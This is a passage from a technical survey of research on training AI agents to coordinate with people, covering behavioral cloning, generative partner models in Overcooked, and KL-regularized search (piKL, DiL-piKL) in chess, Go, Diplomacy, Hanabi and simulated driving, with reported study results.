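In the traffic game described earlier, 20 observed decisions, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for the combined method to train an agent that drove on the same side as a group it had never met. Behavioral cloning on the same 20 decisions failed. In another game, a speaker names one of three landmarks using a vocabulary of 20 symbols, and a listener has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Behavioral cloning could teach the speaker's part, which is a short lookup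 table, but not the listener's, which also requires learning to navigate. The combined method taught both parts with relatively few observations.

The method can reach conventions that self-play misses. In a version of the Stag Hunt, an agent earns 1 point for stepping on a plant, while two agents that step on a stag together earn 5 points each. An agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting rarely earns points early in training, and ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt and scored more than pairs trained by self-play alone.

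However, forcing a policy to match the data can create false equilibria. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If the data forces one player to always choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest reducing the weight w toward zero during training, though a constant weight worked in their own games.

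A more serious limit is that Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes the group already plays an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues rejected this assumption for people, who make mistakes, and instead trained a best response to a clone of human play. Hu and colleagues add that the method suits a small sample from one future partner better than a large collection of games by players of different skill. The method needed few observations in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, but all the partners were programs, so this is little evidence of how many it would need with people.

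### Modeling many partners instead of one

A single clone also blends different people together. Suppose half of the players go around the ring clockwise and half go counterclockwise. A clone that sees only the current state and has no memory may choose a direction afresh at each step, which neither group does. Liang and colleagues address this with a generative model of partners, a model that can produce many different players. Their method is called GAMMA, and it works in three steps:

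- An encoder network compresses a recorded game τ into a short list of 16 numbers, z, that describes the player's style.
- A decoder network predicts the player's next action from z and from what has happened so far in the game.
- For each training game, the program draws a new z, and the decoder plays as the partner that z describes. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to score well with all of these partners.

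The two networks train together to maximize

E[Σ_t ln p(a_t | z, τ_0..t−1)] − β D_KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q is the encoder, p is the decoder and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second uses the KL divergence to keep the styles close to a standard distribution, so that a z drawn at random corresponds to a plausible player. Here the divergence shapes the model of the partner and places no restriction on the agent's own play.

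The recorded games can come from people, programs or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues first train the model on 100,000 games between simulated agents. They then adjust it with a small number of human games and draw z from a distribution centered on the average human style. The model learns to play competently in many situations from the simulated games, and training on the human games shifts it toward the way people play as partners.

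### Does the partner have to resemble a person?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so practicing with it exposes the agent to a wider range of situations, which might help even if the clone were nothing like a person. They thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training, which is supposed to make agents more robust, did no better than self-play, and because planners, which can handle any state, showed the same pattern. The population-based training result is weak evidence because, as Strouse and colleagues note, agents that practice together tend to converge on the same way of playing, and the population had only three members.

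Later experiments favor the alternative explanation, at least in Overcooked. Fictitious Co-Play uses no partners modeled on people, yet its agents played better with people than agents trained with clones did. Strouse and colleagues attributed much of this success to the partly trained, less skilled agents in the training pool, since the method scored significantly lower with people when they left these agents out. They also noticed that people in Overcooked spend most of their time standing still. Agents trained only with skilled programs rarely meet a partner that does this, but clones and partly trained agents do. Training with a clone may therefore help partly by teaching an agent to cope with a slow partner.

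In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of varied situations from the effect of varied partners. They trained ten agents by self-play and periodically had all pairs play together, saving every tenth state. Each agent then continued self-play from these saved states, so it saw situations that other agents create without training with those agents. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in the divided kitchen, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in the ring. They conclude that lack of exposure to unfamiliar states causes most coordination failures in Overcooked. The ring result fits this conclusion less well, since more than half of the gap remained. The test partners were all programs, not people.

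Carroll and colleagues had also proposed testing the alternative by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether it would have to learn more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. A single agent practiced by self-play in kitchens that a program generated from about 10^17 possible layouts, excluding the five original ones. Eighty people then played with it in the ring or in Counter Circuit, neither of which it had seen. It scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the kitchen being tested. It also collided with people least often and received the best ratings for cooperation.

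The highest score, though, went to E3T, a method that trained in the test kitchen and adds randomness to its training partner's actions. E3T comes close to directly testing whether a noisy partner is enough, but it also trains a network to predict the partner's moves, so we can't attribute its score to noise alone.

Training in varied environments doesn't eliminate private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a small game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied positions and varied partners. Of six agents that used no human data, the one trained on both kinds of variety scored highest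 when playing Overcooked with 73 people.

### Comparing human data with no human data

Studies in which people played with both kinds of agent have reached different results. Three years after Strouse and colleagues ran their study with 114 people, Liang and colleagues had 80 people play one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen with both onion and tomato soup. This time clone training beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. The table shows the average scores. The Maximum Entropy Population method rewards the training partners for playing differently from one another.

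| Agent's training partners | Human data? | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Single human clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of both | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

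The two studies may conflict because of how well each one built the method that lost. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training clone, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had. Their Fictitious Co-Play pool drew on 32 self-play runs, while Liang and colleagues used only eight for theirs. For Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues took their human data from the larger collection of Carroll and colleagues.

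In the 2024 study, human data mattered most in the two-soup kitchen, where the single clone beat every agent trained directly with a simulated pool. The CoMeDi pool contained no partners that made tomato soup, so a generative model trained on its games also lacked them, and it scored 34.7. But a generative model of a better simulated pool did as well as the clone without using any human games. Combining human and simulated data gave the highest score in both kitchens, though its lead over the single clone in the two-soup kitchen could easily be due to chance (p = 0.426).

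A follow-up shifted the comparison back in favor of simulated partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) kept the generative model of simulated partners but replaced random sampling with an adversary, a second network that searches for a z that maximizes the agent's regret. Regret is V(π_P, π_P) − V(π_P, π_C), the partner π_P's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent π_C. A partner that plays badly with everyone produces no regret, so the adversary has to find competent partners that the agent handles poorly. When the researchers had the adversary simply minimize the agent's score, it chose partners that did things like stand in a corner.

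The adversary also cannot change the generative model, which keeps it from producing partners that sabotage the game. Forty people played with the agent trained against this adversary and with five others, including one trained with a human clone. In the two-soup kitchen it scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit its score did not differ significantly from that of the agent trained with the generative model and no adversary. The comparison left out the strongest agent in the 2024 study, which trained with a generative model that had learned from both human and simulated games.

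The evidence shows neither that an Overcooked agent needs human data nor that adding some is useless. It is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. The studies by Liang and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues share two authors, Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques. The two of these studies that added varied kitchens included no agent trained on human data.

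Overcooked may also be an easy case for training without people, because both cooks can see everything and neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game in which some players can't see which recipe to cook and must learn it from their partner's signals or actions. In this version, exposure to many unfamiliar states was no longer enough for agents from separate training runs to work together.

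## How does a penalty for departing from human play work?

A best response to a behavioral clone may play in ways that no person would, as long as the clone responds well. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) restricts the agent's own play with a method called piKL. piKL looks for the policy with the highest expected score minus a penalty for departing from an anchor policy. The anchor is usually a clone trained on human games, and it stays fixed while the agent plans.

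### The formula

Consider a single decision. Let Q(a) be the score the agent can expect after action a, τ(a) the anchor's probability of taking that action, and π(a) the agent's. The agent chooses π to maximize

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ D_KL(π‖τ).

The anchor strength λ is the number of points that each nat of divergence costs. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_b τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ).

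Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. If we substitute this for Q(a) in the objective, the terms containing τ cancel and leave

λ ln Z − λ D_KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*. It gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

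For any two actions a and b, the formula implies

π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

To choose between two actions, the agent starts from the odds that people would pick one over the other and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in the actions' scores. When the scores are equal, it chooses between the actions in the same proportions as people do. If people never take an action, the agent never takes it either, however good it is.

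Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the moves are worth 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30, so the most popular move is the worst. Only differences in value matter, so we can subtract 0.20 from each value. At λ = 0.1 the three weights are 0.70, 0.25 × e^0.6 = 0.456 and 0.05 × e^1 = 0.136. Dividing each by their sum, 1.291, gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ.

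| λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Expected score | Divergence from anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planning (anchor alone) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.232 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.297 | 2.57 |

The third move becomes more likely than the first when λ falls below 0.10/ln 14, or about 0.038, because people choose the first move 14 times as often as the third, but it is worth 0.10 less. Values of λ from different games aren't comparable because λ depends on the units of the score. If every score in a game were multiplied by ten, λ would also have to be ten times as large to produce the same play.

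### Several players at once

The formula needs a value for each action, but in a game like Diplomacy that value depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too. Jacob and colleagues combine the penalty with hedge, a standard algorithm that approximates an equilibrium by having simulated players repeat the same decision many times and shift toward whatever would have worked. Their version, piKL-hedge, plans a turn of Diplomacy as follows:

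1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. (An action here is a full set of orders.)
2. Each player draws an action at random from its current policy.
3. A second network, which estimates how good a position is for each player, calculates what each of a player's candidate actions would have been worth against the actions the others drew. This updates Q^t(a), the average value of action a over the t rounds so far.
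4. Each player's policy for the next round becomes proportional to exp[(Q^t(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ_t + λ)], where κ_t is a temperature that keeps the early rounds from reacting too strongly to a few draws.
5. After 512 rounds, the agent averages its policies from all the rounds and draws its real move from the result.

Over the rounds, κ_t shrinks toward zero, and the expression in step 4 approaches τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the single-decision formula. If λ is zero, the anchor has no effect and the procedure is ordinary hedge.

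Jacob and colleagues prove that the final policy π̄ stays close to the anchor. After T rounds,

D_KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (1/λ)(R_T/T + D).

D is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. R_T is the player's regret, the extra penalized score it would have earned over all T rounds by using the best single policy throughout. Regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T, so as T increases, R_T/T goes to zero and the bound approaches D/λ, which halves when λ doubles.

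The proof uses the fact that a player can always copy the anchor, which incurs no penalty and lowers its score by at most D. If a player's average penalty exceeded D by more than its average regret, copying the anchor would have done better than the definition of regret allows. KL divergence is convex, so the averaged policy's divergence can't exceed the average divergence, and the limit on the penalty also limits how far the final policy diverges from the anchor. The theorem holds for any number of players, whatever the others do.

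In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies are also guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within λβ, where β is the largest value of ln(1/τ(a)) over the available actions. A strong anchor can therefore make an agent easier to exploit. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. As λ rose, play moved toward the anchor, and a well-chosen opponent could win more against the agent.

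The method also generalizes an older model of human error. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ). When all players choose this way in response to one another, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes but rarely make serious ones. In the three-move example at λ = 0.1, the uniform anchor gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49, while the human anchor gives 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11 because it also reflects which mistakes people tend to make.

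### Tree search as the same kind of penalty

Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the lines that began with move a, N(a) is how often the search has tried that move, and N is the total number of tries. The second term directs the search toward moves that a policy τ rates as likely and that it has seldom tried. The program then plays each move in proportion to its number of tries.

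Jacob and colleagues draw on a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues, who showed that these proportions approximately maximize

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ D_KL(τ‖π), with λ ≈ c/√N.

AlphaZero learns its prior policy τ from its own games. If τ comes from human games instead, ordinary tree search becomes planning with a penalty for departing from human play, and the exploration constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The formula also implies that a longer search weakens the penalty unless c increases too.

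This divergence runs in the opposite direction to piKL's, so it penalizes the agent heavily for dropping moves that people often make. The best policy under this penalty is π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move example at λ = 0.01, this policy gives the popular first move about 7% probability, compared with 0.06% under piKL. Jacob and colleagues chose piKL's direction because it made the theory and programming of piKL-hedge easier, and they did not find the exact form critical.

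### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tested tree search on human models for chess and Go. For chess, they used Maia, a family of networks that imitate players at particular skill levels, each trained on about ten million games from the website Lichess. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. They measured how often each program's top choice matched the move a person had made, with and without a short search of 50 tries per move. They also had each searching program play 1,000 games against the same network without search. The table shows the results for Go and for the strongest Maia network, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. It lists λ as c/7 because 49 tries remain after the first.

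| c | λ | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against the network alone | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

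Search with a moderate anchor made the program stronger and more human-like. Only the weakest anchor in the table predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone. The improvement in prediction was only about one percentage point for chess, but it was larger for stronger players and in games with more time to think. For players rated 1900 to 1999, it grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the longest games. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players with time to spare plan ahead, which an imitation network does not do explicitly. Networks from KataGo, a leading Go program that learns by self-play, matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

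Others have found that search makes predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute one such result in chess to the use of a standard engine's settings. But *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that adding tree search to a later Maia network, adjusted to imitate individual players, lowered its accuracy by 18.7% on average. That search used c = 1.5 and 100 simulations, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.15, close to a setting that helped in Jacob and colleagues' experiments. So the anchor strength is probably not the whole explanation. Search programs also differ in other details that matter, such as the value they give to untried moves.

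Recent work on human-like chess has moved toward learning how to combine a human model with search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has the engine Stockfish evaluate them, and trains a small network on human games to adjust each move's probability. The adjusted probability is proportional to τ(a) exp(δ(a)), which is the piKL formula with a learned correction δ(a) in place of Q(a)/λ. Because δ is fitted to the moves people played, it is meant to predict human moves accurately, not to achieve a higher score.

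In blitz games by players rated 3000 and above, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, Carlson's measure of prediction error improved by less than 1%. The data needed careful cleaning, because between 76% and 98% of what was collected at the 3000+ level came from bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules.

Other programs aim to play like people as well as predict their moves. Carlson describes the 2025 chess program Allie as running tree search on policy and value networks trained on human games, and searching longer where it predicts a person would think longer. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network, released in July 2024, trained to predict the moves of human players of all ranks and periods. Users can combine it with KataGo's search to make the program play more like a person.

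### Diplomacy without messages

Jacob and colleagues then tested piKL-hedge in no-press Diplomacy. They measured how well each agent predicted the orders in 226 human games that the networks had not trained on, and how it scored in 700 games against six copies of the anchor.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. A penalty can't raise an agent's score against opponents whose behavior it already knows. The score probably rose because piKL-hedge applies the penalty to all seven simulated players, which gives the agent better predictions of opponents who play like people.

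In games among a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not, the λ = 0.001 agent averaged 32.9%. An agent that used the same networks but searched without a penalty and with a different equilibrium-finding algorithm averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. It could also be due to the different algorithm. The difference in predicting human orders is clearer. DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, matched only 29.1% of human orders, and a related agent that began with networks trained on human games matched 37.8%. Jacob and colleagues also added the penalty to a search algorithm for Hanabi, and the resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as imitation did and scored much higher.

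### Assuming one λ for others and playing another

With a single λ, piKL treats every player alike. If λ is large, the agent predicts human mistakes well but repeats them, while if λ is small, it plays strongly but assumes that everyone else does too. Bakhtin and colleagues' algorithm, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), separates the λ that the agent assumes for the other players from the one it uses to choose its own move.

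DiL-piKL replaces the single λ with a range of values. In each round of planning, every simulated player draws a λ at random from the range and uses the policy for that λ. A player who draws a high value stays close to the anchor, and a player who draws a low one mostly pursues its score. This model allows for people of different skill and is less likely to rule out a human mistake. In the three-move example, a model with only λ = 0.01 predicts that a player will almost never make the popular first move. If half of the players have λ = 0.1 instead, the predicted probability of that move is 27%.

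After planning, the agent chooses its real move with a fixed low λ. The other simulated players don't respond to this choice, since real opponents would not know which type of player they were facing. The earlier methods correspond to particular values of the agent's λ and the other players' λ. A low λ for everyone gives an ordinary equilibrium, and a very high λ for everyone gives behavioral cloning. A very high λ for the other players and zero for the agent gives a best response to the clone.

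Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built with this method, assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and it plays with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses higher values for everyone and plays with 0.01, so that its openings are as varied as people's. The penalty on its later moves is very weak. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, and at λ = 0.0001 an advantage of 0.001 multiplies an action's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The anchor therefore mainly affects how Diplodocus expects other players to behave and has much less influence on which available action it chooses.

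### The penalty in self-play training

Jacob and colleagues used piKL only for planning, with a value network trained on human games. Such a network learns what positions were worth to the people who played them, including those who went on to blunder. Bakhtin and colleagues put DiL-piKL inside self-play training to learn better values. They call the combined algorithm RL-DiL-piKL. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

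- A policy network proposes candidate actions for every player.
- DiL-piKL computes each player's policy, using the value network to score outcomes and the human clone as the anchor.
- The value network adjusts its estimate of the current position toward the average value of the next position under these policies.
- The policy network learns to imitate the computed policies, which improves its next set of proposals.

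The anchor in RL-DiL-piKL never changes, so it keeps pulling the players toward human play throughout training. DORA trained in almost the same way, but its equilibrium search had no penalty, and it predicted human moves less and less well as training went on. The same happened to an agent whose networks began as imitations of people but trained without a penalty, so starting from human data is not enough by itself. One version of Diplodocus kept its prediction accuracy high while its score rose.

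That version, Diplodocus-High, trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, while Diplodocus-Low trained with 0.0001 and 0.1. In games among a varied pool of programs, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The best agent trained without a penalty scored 20%, the agent that began with human data and then drifted scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%. All of these agents used the same network design, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. An approximate best response to the clone, trained in the same way, scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that it did worse because people make very bad moves less often than the clone does, and because it overfitted to the clone. Both versions of Diplodocus also did well in a tournament with people.

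Training with such a penalty predates RL-DiL-piKL. AlphaStar, an agent that reached expert level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained with a KL penalty for departing from a human-imitating policy, to aid exploration and keep strategies diverse. In RL-DiL-piKL, the penalty also provides the model of how other players will behave.

### Simulated driving

Researchers have also applied the idea to self-driving cars, which have to follow the conventions of human drivers. Cars can learn to drive by self-play in a simulator, but if they are rewarded only for reaching a destination without crashing, nothing prevents them from speeding, cutting in or driving in reverse. In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky tried anchoring self-play to human driving in 200 traffic scenarios. Larger experiments followed in 2025 and 2026.

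*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL penalty in the same direction as piKL's. Its anchor is a large network trained on recorded human driving. During training, the anchor takes the entire scene as input, while each car's policy gets only the car's surroundings. Each car also receives a reward of α ln τ(a), which is higher for actions to which the anchor assigns more probability. In a single decision, the two terms together make the best policy proportional to τ(a)^(1+α/λ) exp(Q(a)/λ), which favors common human actions more strongly than people do. If α equals λ and all actions are worth the same, the policy takes an action 88% of the time that people take 70% of the time in the three-move example.

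On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the policy trained by self-play with an anchor scored 0.741, and self-play without an anchor scored 0.710. The best model that only imitated people scored 0.766, but it was about ten times slower to run.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human driving data the anchor needs. They trained clones on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings, then ran self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for departing from the clone. The penalty used D_KL(τ‖π), the same direction of divergence as tree search. Every road user in training was a copy of the policy, whereas in the main experiments by Chang and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded human paths, so human data also entered training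 through their movements.

In tests, the car drove among replays of recorded traffic. Without a penalty, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. This fell to 1.4% with a penalty based on a clone trained on 10 minutes of human driving, 0.7% with 30 minutes and 0.6% with 3 hours, and 30 hours brought no further improvement. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share above 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. With the penalty, the car kept more distance, gave way at intersections and took 64 steps on average to finish a trip instead of 38. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios with the 30-minute clone compared with 0.6% without a penalty. The penalty raised its score for realistic traffic from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further.

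The car drove much better than the clone that served as its anchor, so the anchor did not have to be a good driver. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't yet know how sensitive the method is to the anchor's quality, or exactly how self-play corrects its mistakes. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the car caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. All the tests were in simulation, and recorded drivers don't react to the car, so the results show that it fits in with how people drove in the recordings, but not how people would respond to it.

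## How well do agents tied to human play do with real people?

The most direct evidence comes from two 2022 experiments in which people played Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy with human-anchored agents. Both also included an agent that was a best response to an ordinary behavioral clone, which can be used to assess what the regularization penalty adds once an agent already has a model of human play.

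### The piKL3 agent in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues built their Hanabi agent, piKL3, from about 240,000 two-player games on Board Game Arena, both weak and strong. The players in these games averaged 15.88 points. A model trained to imitate these players predicted 63.6% of the moves in games it had not seen and averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. It outscored the human players partly because it always made the move it rated most likely, and so avoided their rarer mistakes.

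The method then applies the piKL penalty at three stages. The first stage builds a better human model. A clone trained on players of mixed skill plays at roughly one middling level, so an agent that practices with it learns little about working with strong players. To get a range of levels, the researchers add planning to the clone. Before each move, a separate network predicts which cards the player might be holding. For each legal action, the program plays the game out many times from these predictions and averages the final scores. It then uses piKL to weigh these averages against the probabilities the clone assigns to each action.

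Each player in each game drew its own anchor strength, λ, from a range centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. Suppose people take one action ten times as often as another. At λ = 10, the rarer action becomes equally likely only if it is worth 23 points more (10 × ln 10), which is nearly a whole game's score. At λ = 1, it needs an advantage of only 2.3 points. The researchers generated 250,000 games, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a new imitation network on them. The network takes the anchor strength as an input, so it can play at different levels. Paired with a copy of itself, it averaged 21.81 points at the setting closest to the clone and 22.66 at the setting furthest from it.

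In the second stage, an agent learns a best response to this network, whose level changes from game to game. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ ln τ(a), where Q(a) is its estimate of the final score and τ is the original clone. Because λ is 0.1, an action that people choose a tenth as often as another is still chosen if its estimated score is more than 0.23 points higher. The penalty mostly breaks near-ties in favor of what people usually do.

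The third stage is another search, which runs during the real game. A network can make terrible choices in situations it never met in training, and strangers often create such situations. Simulating a few turns is often enough to expose these mistakes. The search uses λ = 2 and is anchored to the trained best response, not the human clone, so it guards against blunders but does little to pull the agent toward human play.

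For comparison, the researchers trained a best response to the original clone, with no penalty and no search. This baseline averaged 23.19 with the clone, 3.5 points more than the clone scored with a copy of itself. The piKL3 best response averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 with partners much stronger than the clone. Hu and colleagues interpret the baseline's high score with a weak partner as a sign that it overfitted by learning to exploit the clone's quirks. This is plausible, but the score alone can't show it, because a good best response should also score well with a weak partner.

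### Games with strangers and with experts

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Board Game Arena's forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and Hanabi groups on Discord. Each tester played three games in random order, one with the baseline, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the agents waited before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. A team that lost all three lives scored zero. The table shows average scores by the testers' self-described skill, with standard errors for the whole group.

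| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

piKL3 and the baseline are statistically indistinguishable. Over 56 games, piKL3 earned 25 points more than the baseline, and 20 of those points came from games with the two newcomers. The baseline did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, who made up most of the group. Games that score zero make the results vary so much that detecting a half-point difference would take thousands of games.

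Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but this lead is also uncertain. piKL3 led the experts by 2.6 points, about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the games as independent. Hu and colleagues note that advanced players mostly play with people they know and rarely choose the standard two-player game. Experts did far better than either agent when the tester was also an expert, probably because serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Fewer such players use Board Game Arena, the only source of the agents' human data.

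The researchers suspected that piKL3's advantage would appear with strong players, so they ran another experiment in which experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between piKL3 and the baseline. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the baseline (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline (p = 0.058).

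A one-point gain matters more near the top of the scale than lower down. Hu and colleagues report that training an agent from 20 points to 21 takes about as long as reaching 20 from scratch. However, the statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Both p-values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 did better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The same experts also played many of the games, so the games are not fully independent.

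This experiment doesn't measure zero-shot coordination either, since an expert who plays ten games with an agent can learn its habits. piKL3 also differs from the baseline in three ways: it practiced with a better human model, trained with a penalty, and searches during play. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test these components separately. Search improves play in most games, so it could account for much of the gain.

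### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game no-press Diplomacy tournament with 62 people from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organizers paid players by the hour, not by results, to discourage them from secretly working together.

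Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, one trained with higher anchor strengths and the other with lower ones. BRBot was an approximate best response to a plain human clone, and DORA had trained by self-play without human data. To keep games short, each game ended at a random point from the game year 1909 onward, though the contractor who ran the games ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than planned. In a drawn game, a player's score was the square of its number of supply centers, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. The table lists the agents alongside two of the strongest human players. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for the country each player drew, and the ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

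| Player | Average score | Elo rating | Rank | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 | 50 |
| Most active person | 22% ± 3% | 136 | 5 | 57 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 | 50 |

An even share would be 14.3%, and both versions of Diplodocus won nearly twice that. Among players with more than two games, they had the two highest average scores. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot on these games alone. They conclude only that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. They also note that Diplodocus beat BRBot by a much wider margin in the games among programs described earlier.

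DORA's 13% is close to an even share, so an agent trained without human data could do about as well as the average player in a group that included beginners. DORA did worse with the groups of human-like programs described earlier. It may have done better in the mixed group because some of its opponents there were weak.

Scores don't show what the agents were like to play with, so Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to review games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert saw seven games by each agent, one with the agent playing each country, and no two experts saw the same games. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner and one preferred Diplodocus-High.

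The experts agreed on little else. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and its cooperation poor, while another called it "very strong" and praised how it signaled alliances. The third ranked BRBot second for strength, ahead of Diplodocus-High, and expected Diplodocus-High to be the least pleasant partner because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". With only seven games per agent, the experts' opinions may reflect which games they happened to see.

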